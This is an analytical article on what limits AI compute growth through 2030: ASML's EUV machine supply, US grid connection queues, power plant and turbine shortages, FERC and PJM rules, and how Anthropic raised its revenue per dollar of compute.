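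Export rules stop Chinese companies from buying EUV machines, but they still buy older lithography equipment, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Dylan Patel said all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production used ASML's older machines. He expects China to have its own working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make them in large numbers. ASML had the technology working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. Huawei partly compensates for the lack of EUV by joining two processors in one package.

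So abundant power doesn't make up for missing chips. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether chips or power will limit the United States, where companies can buy the best chips and have more trouble finding electricity. In the longer run, China could become a second large source of chips. Dylan Patel thinks it could overtake the rest of the world in chipmaking if AI takes until the mid-2030s to transform the economy, but that would add little to supply before 2030.

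### The fastest growth through 2030

Dylan Patel's method gives an upper limit on supply. The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines when he spoke. The table below starts from 275 and adds ASML's planned output, with a third increase of 30% in 2029. It counts each machine from the year after ASML makes it, and assumes that three and a half machines make a gigawatt of AI chips a year. The third column shows how many gigawatts of AI chips the world could make if it used its EUV machines for nothing else.

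The last two columns show what buyers would need if sales of new compute grew 2.2-fold a year, as the spending trend implies, or threefold, as they must for the world's stock to keep tripling. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so each gigawatt of new chips provided about a million H100-equivalents. The calculation assumes that the number per gigawatt rises by a third each year.

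| Year | EUV machines in use | Most AI chips they could make, GW | Needed if new compute grows 2.2x a year, GW | Needed if it grows 3x a year, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 | 22 | 30 |
| 2027 | 340 | 97 | 37 | 68 |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 | 61 | 152 |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 | 101 | 342 |
| 2030 | 680 | 194 | 167 | 769 |

If the supply of AI chips tripled every year, by 2028 there would not be enough EUV machines to make them. Supply would probably fall short sooner, because tripling in 2027 would take 70% of the world's EUV capacity and much more packaging and memory than manufacturers have planned.

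Growth of 2.2x barely fits under the ceiling until 2030. AI's share of EUV capacity would have to rise from 28% in 2026 to 86% in 2030. That would leave about 95 EUV machines for phones, PCs, ordinary servers and everything else that needs them, half as many as now. AI chip production, measured in gigawatts, would have to grow 66% a year. That is somewhat faster than the mid-to-high 50s TSMC forecast in January, though Wei now expects growth above that forecast.

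The planned machines therefore limit sustained growth in new compute to roughly 2.2x a year. The world's stock of compute would reach about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, 64 times the 2025 total, or an average growth of 2.3x a year. If total AI revenue grew tenfold a year over the same period, revenue per unit of compute would have to grow 4.3x a year.

The ceiling depends heavily on the estimate that each gigawatt needs three and a half machines. Dylan Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is only a third of the speed ASML quotes for its current model, probably because his average includes older machines and real chips need longer exposures. If upgrades and faster models cut the requirement to two and a half machines per gigawatt, the ceiling would rise 40%, and threefold growth would stop being possible in 2029 instead of 2028. ASML may also manage to make more than 110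 machines in 2028. But the ceiling could be too high, because it assumes that memory and packaging keep up, that no chips wear out and that nothing interrupts production in Taiwan.

Buyers' lack of money could limit growth in chip supply before a shortage of chipmaking machines does. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the 167 gigawatts of 2030 would cost more than $8 trillion, or about 7% of last year's world output.

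## How fast power and data centres can be added

If ASML's planned machines kept chip output growing 2.2-fold a year, the AI chips made in 2030 alone would need 167 gigawatts of power. The United States uses about 490 gigawatts of electricity on average. Without new data centres and the electricity to run them, the chips would go unused.

### From empty site to working chips

A developer first needs land and zoning and environmental permits, then asks the local utility for a grid connection. The utility or the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand, simulates how the new site would change power flows at peak demand. If a line or substation would overload, the utility has to upgrade it. Meanwhile, the developer orders transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. Builders put up the halls and the cooling system, which in new AI sites pumps liquid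 through metal plates beside the chips. Technicians install and test the chips last.

| Step | Typical time | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months, longer if residents object | First |
| Grid connection | One to seven years | Alongside construction |
| Large transformers and gas turbines | Two years or more from order | Alongside construction, if the developer orders early |
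| Buildings and cooling | Eight months to two years | After permits |
| Chip installation | Three to six months | Hall by hall, while builders finish the rest |

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the longest waits for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Waits there can reach seven years.

Most of these steps overlap, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. Suppose permits take six months, construction a year and chip installation four months. The site is ready after 22 months, but if its grid connection takes five years, it stands idle for more than three years.

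xAI avoided that wait at Colossus 1 in Memphis. When the site opened in 2024 the grid could supply only 8 megawatts, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, reports that the company had 140 megawatts running in 122 days.

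Bigger programmes move more slowly. OpenAI and its partners plan more than 9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2029 in their Stargate programme. By April 2026 they had 0.3 gigawatts working, all in Abilene, Texas, and were building at six more American sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Reaching 9 gigawatts by the end of 2029 would require capacity to grow about 2.5-fold a year.

### How much electricity data centres use

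Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand.

AI accounts for a growing share of data-centre electricity use. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. In that scenario, according to Our World in Data, AI sites would use about as much electricity in 2030 as all other data centres combined. That implies AI used roughly 160 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts, and would use roughly 475 TWh in 2030. Epoch AI put AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This is broadly consistent with the 18-gigawatt average, because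 capacity was much lower at the start of the year and sites seldom draw their maximum power.

Older forecasts have a mixed record:

- In early 2024 the IEA said that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies, which together used 460 TWh in 2022, could double their use towards 2026, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). If data centres grow another 17% in 2026 they will use about 570 TWh. Cryptocurrencies would need another 350 TWh to complete the doubling, which is very unlikely.
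- In April 2025 the IEA forecast 945 TWh for 2030, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. Growth in 2025 matched that path, though one year is a weak test of a five-year forecast.
- SemiAnalysis forecast in early 2024 that American AI would need more than 28 gigawatts by 2026, up from 3 in 2023. Its staff call the prediction very accurate in Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, and Epoch AI's worldwide figure suggests they were about right.
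- Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

The IEA's 2030 figure depends on growth slowing sharply to about 25% a year, which is a tripling in five years. Its satellite tracking found that capacity at the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, or more than doubled each year. The IEA considers growth faster than 25% a year unlikely in the near term because grid connections, equipment and chips are in short supply, but it sees more room for surprise after 2030.

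If the IEA is right, compute will grow more slowly than chipmakers could supply it. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware does about 40% more calculation per watt each year, so three times the electricity would run about 16 times the compute in 2030. Compute would grow by an average of 1.7x a year, compared with 2.3x if chipmaking machines were the only limit. For AI revenue to grow tenfold a year, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise 5.7-fold every year.

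American forecasts are much more modest. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expects the country to use 4,306 TWh of electricity in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027, up from 4,216 TWh in 2025, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The increase for 2026 equals about 10 gigawatts of constant demand across all uses, from heat pumps to factories. In January the agency forecast growth of 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA forecasts strongest four-year growth in U.S. electricity demand since 2000* (2026). It now expects about 2.1% and 1.5%.

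The top of a 2024 forecast for US data centres' electricity use looks out of reach. Data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the forecast, repeated in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026), put their share at 6.7% to 12% in 2028. To reach 12%, their use would have to rise by about 70 TWh a year from 2023. The EIA expects electricity sales to the entire commercial sector, which includes data centres, to rise by 54 TWh in 2026 and 43 TWh in 2027. Data centres could make up some of the difference by generating their own electricity.

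Grid operators expect far more. PJM, the largest, serves 67 million people in 13 mostly mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. In 2025 it forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Forecasts like this rely on developers' plans, many of which developers abandon.

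### What American power plants can supply

The United States has somewhat under 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity. It added 53 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2002, and developers planned a record 86 gigawatts for 2026, according to WAM's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach record high in 2026* (2026). Developers don't always build as much as they plan. In 2025 they added 27.2 gigawatts of solar power, when the Energy Information Administration (EIA) had expected 32.5, according to PV Tech's *EIA* (2026).

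Most of the planned 86 gigawatts can't run around the clock. Solar makes up 43.4 gigawatts, batteries 24, wind 11.8 and gas 6.3. On average, a solar farm produces about a quarter of its maximum and a wind farm about a third, while batteries only store electricity for later use. If the gas plants run 60% of the time, a record year of building adds about 19 gigawatts of average output.

AI alone could use most of that. At 2.2-fold growth, the world's new AI chips in 2026 would need about 22 gigawatts. Almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute was in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If that share holds for the new chips, those in the United States would need about 16 gigawatts.

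The EIA's forecast of 10 gigawatts of total growth is hard to reconcile with this, though some chips sold in 2026 won't be in use until 2027 and few sites draw their full rated power. Existing power plants can also help, since they produce less than 40% of what they would at constant full power, but much of the unused capacity is solar and wind, or old gas plants that owners keep for the hottest days.

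### Waiting for a connection

*Works in Progress* argues that America has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centres. Slow grid connections also delay new power plants. A typical plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gramlich, a grid expert quoted in *Fortune* (2026), said the industry "got out of practice" during 25 years of little growth in demand. He attributes about half of today's growth in demand to data centres and the rest to electric cars, heating and new factories.

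The grid connection queue is first-come, first-served and costs developers little to join, so they file speculative requests, sometimes for one project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, grid operators may have to repeat their studies of the projects behind it. In one case, a repeat study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

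The size of the queue to connect to the grid is a poor measure of demand. In Fortune (2026), the investor Vinod Khosla puts the queue at more than 2,600 gigawatts of projects, over twice existing US generating capacity. In October 2025, data centres asking to connect to the main Texas grid requested 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Most of these projects will never be built, but they still cause delays because grid operators have to work through bad requests to reach good ones.

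PJM has also run short of generation. It pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high, at a price set by auction. In July 2026, its auction for 2028–29 hit the price cap of $325 per megawatt per day and still fell 6.8 gigawatts short (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). PJM arranged a one-off purchase to fill the gap, but put it on hold at the last minute after federal regulators objected to how it would divide the cost (Howland 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

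### Gas turbines and local opposition

Gas plants can run at any hour, which suits data centres, but few will open soon. Customers ordered 70% more gas turbines in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA lists turbines as a bottleneck. Taylor and Reolfi (2026) found in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* that plans for fossil-fuel plants had rebounded but still faced a shortage of turbines. Developers seem serious about these plants, since they cancelled only 1.5 of the 51.6 gigawatts planned at the start of 2025. Only 6.3 gigawatts of gas capacity is due in 2026, so most of the newly planned capacity can't open before the last years of the decade.

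Politicians can stop a data centre even where power is available. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas announced a pause on new data centres. The EIA cut its forecast for growth in Texas's electricity demand in 2027 from 14% to 6%, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026). The pause accounts for part of the fall in the national forecast for 2027. It matters for AI because Texas had been one of the quickest places to connect a data centre. Plaintiffs now argue in lawsuits that such pauses are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!

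Much of the opposition is about electricity bills, and the evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. Wholesale prices in PJM's area rose by about 76% in a year. *Tom's Hardware* reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed the jump directly to data centres, while Ostrovsky, also relying on a market monitor, says they contributed up to a quarter of it. He adds that some analysts blame PJM's own forecasts, since prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with faster-growing demand had lower average retail prices, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

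Residents near on-site generators also complain about air pollution. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI set up its turbines.

### Rules on who pays

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the transmission of electricity between states. On 18 June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large customers or rewrite them. It did not include the main Texas operator. FERC told them to deal with five matters:

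- faster studies of requests to connect
- protection for other customers against paying for a data centre's grid upgrades
- sites that have their own power plants
- cheaper or quicker service for customers who agree to cut their use on request
- joint studies of new power plants and the large customers near them

The orders didn't change any rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. Grid operators had 60 days to answer and could ask for up to 90 more. Most filed their proposals in mid-November.

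PJM wants to study data centres and power plants together in a single 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the current one. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results won't arrive before late 2028. Utilities will then have to build whatever upgrades the studies show are needed, so the reform can hardly affect supply before 2029.

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the six grid operators' proposals. New England's operator would require data centres that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, would limit the upgrade costs shared with other customers to $500,000 per megawatt and $25 million per connection. For a one-gigawatt site, the $25 million limit works out to $25,000 per megawatt, and the data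 centre would pay any costs above it. Those costs would be small for a company spending $50 billion on the site.

Rules on who loses power first have proved harder to settle. In August PJM proposed cutting off new sites of 50 megawatts or more before other customers during shortages, unless they had arranged their own supply. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and looked discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Under PJM's November proposal, customers could connect sooner if they agreed to cut their use within five minutes of being told to. Failing to do so once would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.

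### Ways round the grid

xAI showed that on-site gas turbines can save years. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the planned American projects. A site that relies on its own turbines needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. These sites also compete with utilities for scarce turbines, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster for the industry as a whole.

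Batteries have grown faster than any other part of the grid. American grid battery capacity reached 55.7 gigawatts in September 2026, up 18.2 gigawatts in a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). Batteries run down after a few hours, so they help with evening peaks but can't power a data centre through a cloudy week. Data centres also use them to smooth their own power demand, which can swing by more than half of a site's capacity within a second.

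Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which would supply about 0.8 gigawatts. The EIA expects nuclear power's share of American electricity to stay at its 2025 level of 18% in 2026 and 2027, so restarts are not yet adding much.

Grid companies build for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so the grid has spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at times of peak demand, the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. For one site, that is the same as switching off completely for 22 hours a year. On a $50 billion site that lasts five years, 22 hours of lost work costs about $25 million, which is cheap if it lets the site open even a day sooner.

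Flexible power use has delivered very little so far. Google is paying the company Voltus to line up as much as 100 megawatts of flexible capacity in homes and businesses in PJM's area, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*. That is about a seventieth of PJM's shortfall. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be cutting their power use if it were easy. Until 2026, most grid operators also had few ways to reward them for it.

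**Many smaller sites.** Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. They are doing so, and the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Serving customers is easier to spread across sites than training because each request needs only a small group of chips.

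**Building abroad.** Other countries have queues too. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The Gulf states have money and gas, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the region. The IEA also notes that data centres in conflict zones have been attacked.

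### What a gigawatt costs

The main argument that the United States can find enough electricity for AI is that electricity is a small part of AI's cost. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gave an older estimate for a one-gigawatt site of $10 billion for the building and $20 billion for the chips. The total is now about $50 billion, which leaves $40 billion for chips and servers if the building still costs $10 billion. The table spreads both costs over five years and adds a year of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. It leaves out staff and maintenance.

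| | Cost to build, $ billion | Cost per year, $ billion | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 40 | 8.0 | 75% |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | 10 | 2.0 | 19% |
| Electricity | | 0.7 | 7% |
| Total | 50 | 10.7 | |

Even at the average household price of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a data centre would not normally pay, the electricity would cost $1.6 billion a year, or 14% of the total. The highest price PJM would pay in its one-off purchase, $555 per megawatt per day, is about $0.2 billion a year for a gigawatt.

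A developer could also build its own gas plant. The *Asterisk* article cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for one gigawatt. The IEA's 30% to 70% of extra capacity raises that to between $4.6 billion and $6 billion, which adds 9% to 12% to the $50 billion. The turbine shortage has probably raised the price since then, but even doubling the plant's cost would keep the addition below a quarter of the $50 billion.

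A finished data centre that stands idle loses about $0.8 billion a month as its chips and buildings age, which is more than its electricity bill for a year. A company should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price for electricity if that lets it open a few months earlier.

### Is power the limit?

CSIS calls access to electricity the binding constraint on computing capacity in the United States, and chips a secondary concern, because hyperscalers can't get enough power even for the chips they already own. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and Ostrovsky says supply will "probably" keep up. He notes that American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. On this view, the country stopped building power plants because it didn't need more, and it can start again.

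Recent evidence mostly supports Epoch AI's view for the next year or so. TSMC said in October that the hyperscalers were ready for its chips. Memory and packaging were in short supply at the time, which wouldn't happen if large numbers of chips were waiting for power. PJM's failed auction is weaker evidence for CSIS than it looks, because PJM had capped the price at a level that hardly matters to an AI company.

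One company can outbid others for a turbine, but the industry as a whole can't buy more turbines than the factories make, and paying more would not have ended the pause in Texas. AI companies can pay very high prices for power, but they still need grid operators, manufacturers and state governments to move faster than they have in decades.

Powering new chips gets much harder after 2027. If chip output keeps rising 2.2-fold a year and three-quarters of the chips go to the United States, the American share of the chips made in 2028 would need about 46 gigawatts. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use for all purposes will rise by about 420 TWh over five years, equivalent to a constant 48 gigawatts. All the on-site gas generation that the IEA expects by 2030 would power little more than half of those chips.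 Unless the country builds power plants several times faster than forecasters expect, many of the chips will have to go abroad, or chipmakers will sell fewer of them.

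## How much revenue each unit of computing can earn

The planned supply of chipmaking machines and electricity would let the world's compute grow 1.7x to 2.3x a year. For AI revenue to grow tenfold a year, each unit of compute would then have to earn four to six times as much every year. Anthropic came close to that rate once, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware drew the figures below from the company's prospectus.

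| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14x |
| Compute spending, $ billion | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8x |
| Share of compute spent serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% | 0.61x |
| Revenue per serving dollar | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6.0x |

The three lower changes multiply to give the top one (3.8 × 0.61 × 6.0 = 14). On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the larger compute budget accounts for 51% of the growth and the rise in revenue per serving dollar for 68%. The fall in the serving share subtracts 19%, so Anthropic did not grow by moving compute into serving. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, more than twice as fast as spending on serving.

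The sixfold figure is the least certain in the table. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. If it had counted idle chips as serving in 2025 and as research in 2026, revenue per dollar spent on serving would have risen without any real change. Revenue per dollar of all compute doesn't depend on that division, and it rose 3.7-fold, from $0.50 to $1.82.

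Cloud companies also take a cut of the sales they make for Anthropic. Sales, marketing and partner fees rose from 10% to 19% of revenue, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times, and subtracting them lowers the sixfold gain to about 5.4-fold. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic doesn't reveal how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each. All three also sell it compute, and Amazon and Google are among its largest investors, so outsiders can't tell whether a low price for chips is a real saving or part of a wider deal in which Anthropic gives something in return.

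### Why each dollar of compute earned more

The quarterly figures show how quickly the gain came. Some of the spending figures are differences between totals for longer periods in Sacra's profile and the prospectus. The table leaves out the last quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Compute spending, $ billion | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
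| Q3 2025 | 2.05 | $0.67 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

Anthropic links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so when sales surged in early 2026, much of the new revenue came from computing it had already agreed to pay for. The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* reported in the spring that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and compute costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue, or about $6.1 billion. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and about $5.6 billion. The Daily Upside's *Pre-IPO, Anthropic Shows Up OpenAI with Surprise Profit Projection* said timing probably mattered more than efficiency, because Anthropic had been slower than OpenAI to sign huge data-centre deals.

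A company can gain from filling its spare capacity only once. Fuller use could explain a sixfold gain by itself only if the serving chips were busy no more than a sixth of the time in early 2025. 22V Research assumes that Anthropic's chips are 60% busy in 2026. Going from 60% to 100% would be a 1.7x gain, and no lab can get all of that, because customers send most of their requests while they are awake. Labs can fill some of the quiet hours with training or with discounted batch processing for jobs that can wait, which Anthropic already sells.

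Serving AI models is getting cheaper. Newer chips produce more tokens per watt, and engineers keep finding ways to do less calculation per answer. With prompt caching, for example, the system saves its work on a text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long manual, instead of processing it again. Labs also send easy questions to smaller models. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, told Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that people use the tools inefficiently, as if they were asking Albert Einstein how to open a bottle of wine. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Such gains can recur every year, but competition makes companies pass much of them on to customers through lower prices.

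Labs raised prices in spring 2026. OpenAI set GPT-5.5's list price at twice GPT-5.4's, but customers' costs rose by only 49% to 92% because its answers were shorter. Anthropic kept Opus 4.7's price per token the same as its predecessor's but changed the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The same text could count as up to 47% more tokens, and costs rose by 12% to 27% for prompts over 2,000 tokens. Part of the increase paid for extra computation, since the model had more tokens to process.

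Customers can also move up to a stronger model. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A customer who switches from Sonnet to Fable pays five times as much per token, but revenue per chip rises by less than that because bigger models need more compute per token. The lab gains only the part of the price increase that exceeds the extra cost. It can repeat this with each model that customers can't match elsewhere, but the spring's price rises didn't last, and both companies were cutting prices by autumn.

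**Cheaper chips and few free users** help explain why Anthropic earns more per dollar of compute than OpenAI, but not why Anthropic's own figure rose. Free access to Claude took at most 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 and 5% a year earlier. Free users dominate OpenAI's demand. Anthropic has also relied mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. That advantage is shrinking for now, because the capacity Anthropic has bought from SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda runs on Nvidia hardware.

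Together these changes raised Anthropic's serving margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving, from 12% to 85% between the two half-years. Revenue per dollar spent on serving is 1 ÷ (1 − margin). In 2024 the margin was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so each dollar spent on serving brought in only 52 cents. The company had hoped to reach 77% by 2028 and passed that two years early.

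For revenue per dollar spent on serving to rise another sixfold, the margin would have to reach 97.6% and rivals would have to keep their prices unchanged as their costs fell. Most of the possible gain from higher margins has already happened.

### What short-term compute did to the ratio

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute fell 17% in the third quarter of 2026. It gained $1.25 of extra revenue for each extra dollar it spent on compute that quarter, down from $3.15 in the second quarter.

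Anthropic blamed its swing from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Only the compute spending affects the ratio. The company said short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more.

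Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic says it lost to lower prices raises the third-quarter ratio from $1.72 to $1.78. For short-term compute to explain the rest of the fall from $2.08, the published figures imply that it would have to cost at least roughly 40% more than the same capacity on a long contract. That is plausible, since chip rents rose about 30% in 2026 and many of the long contracts date from before the rise. If the premium was smaller, some of the fall came from compute growing faster than sales.

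Expensive compute lowers revenue per dollar spent but not revenue per chip, because a rented chip does the same work whatever it costs. It therefore hurts Anthropic's profits more directly than its growth. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity in data centres run on its behalf, and that TechCrunch thought the fall was more likely to be temporary than lasting.

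The ratio of revenue to compute spending could fall further before it recovers. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX should deliver its full capacity in December, at $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent another $4.9 billion in the third quarter on compute that wasn't short-term. If it keeps both, its compute bill in early 2027 will be at least $14 billion a quarter. Revenue would then have to grow 32% a quarter for two quarters to bring the ratio back to its June level of $2.08. That is well within reach, given that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter.

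### Why efficiency alone doesn't raise revenue

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs fall much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

Suppose a lab triples its compute in a year, and each unit can do 13 times as much of last year's work. The lab can now serve 39 times as much of that work. If competition has also pushed its price down 13-fold, revenue only triples, in line with compute, because the fall in price cancels the gain in efficiency. To grow revenue tenfold from that work, the lab would have to sell 130 times as much of it, more than three times what its chips could produce.

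OpenAI's record fits this arithmetic. Its models became far cheaper for a given quality between 2023 and 2025, yet it earned about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in each of those years. More efficient models don't automatically raise revenue per gigawatt.

22V Research's estimate that Anthropic could take in a little over $200 billion a year from 7 gigawatts also combines a lower price with more tokens per gigawatt. It works out to about $29 billion per gigawatt at $1.00 per million tokens, compared with $22.5 billion at $1.75 in the firm's 2026 scenario. Each gigawatt would have to produce 2.2 times as many tokens, but revenue per gigawatt would rise by only 27% because customers get most of the improvement through the lower price.

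Anthropic's September price cuts also worked this way. The company said that customers' costs per task fell because it had lowered its prices and made the models more efficient, and that its margins had not shrunk. If the margin stays the same, so does revenue per dollar spent on serving the models. After a 40% cut in what customers pay per task, Anthropic's revenue stays level only if they buy 67% more tasks.

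A lab can escape falling prices by selling work that nobody could buy a year earlier and that has no cheap substitute yet. This is why most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of a fixed level of capability falls 3.6-fold in six months, so a lab without new models would soon face competitors selling the same capability for about a quarter of its price.

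### Taking compute from research

Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Heim gives a similar figure of about 60% for research and development, based on recent reports about the industry. If Anthropic moved all its compute to serving and found customers for it at the same price, revenue would rise 3.8-fold.

If the price of Anthropic's now-frozen models fell 3.6-fold in six months, nearly all of the gain would be gone by then. This estimate is a little pessimistic, because its engineers could keep making the old models cheaper to run and customers might buy more at lower prices. Even so, the risk of such a loss is why labs treat research as part of the cost of staying in business.

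*Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways*, from the newsletter OnlyCFO, makes the same point using Anthropic's accounts. Ordinary software companies can sell a product for years after developing it, so they reasonably leave development out of their gross margins, but Anthropic has to keep replacing its models. If half of its research and development spending counted as a cost of sales, its 85% gross margin in the first half of 2026 would fall to about 55%. The newsletter calls that share arbitrary, and the true share would depend on how much research Anthropic needs just to keep its present customers.

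A lab has more room to shift compute from research to serving customers when its total compute grows more slowly. Labs in effect train this year on the capacity they will use to serve customers next year. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving in the first half of 2026, almost exactly what it had spent on all its compute a year earlier. If its compute budget then only doubled in a year and its research spending stayed flat, serving could rise from 27% to about 60% of the budget, a 4.4-fold increase in spending on serving.

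So in the first year of a compute slowdown, revenue growth could slow much less than compute growth, provided that customers wanted the extra capacity. Anthropic would also have to accept a year without growth in research while its rivals expanded theirs, and it could not repeat the shift in the second year.

On a generous estimate, the two remaining gains would together multiply revenue per unit of compute by 2.7 to 5.5, but only once. Raising the serving share from 27% to 50% would multiply it by 1.9. Raising the serving margin from 85% to 90% would multiply it by a further 1.5, or by 2.9 if the margin reached 95%. Tenfold growth needs four to six times as much revenue per unit of compute every year, so these gains would cover about one year at best. After that, customers would have to pay more for each hour of a chip's work because the work had become more valuable.

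### What limits the price of AI work

Customers will pay less for an AI than the value of the work it replaces or speeds up, or they would have no reason to buy it. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, who says that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". If a team's compute costs as much as its people, the team has to produce twice as much to keep the cost of each piece of work the same. An Nvidia research team may manage that, but a typical accounts department uses AI to do the same work with fewer people, so it has to pay for the compute out of its existing wage bill.

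Many customers cap their AI use in dollars. Uber apparently used up a year's AI budget in four months and now caps spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Walmart has adopted similar caps. A senior Uber executive questioned whether rising token use was producing features that customers valued.

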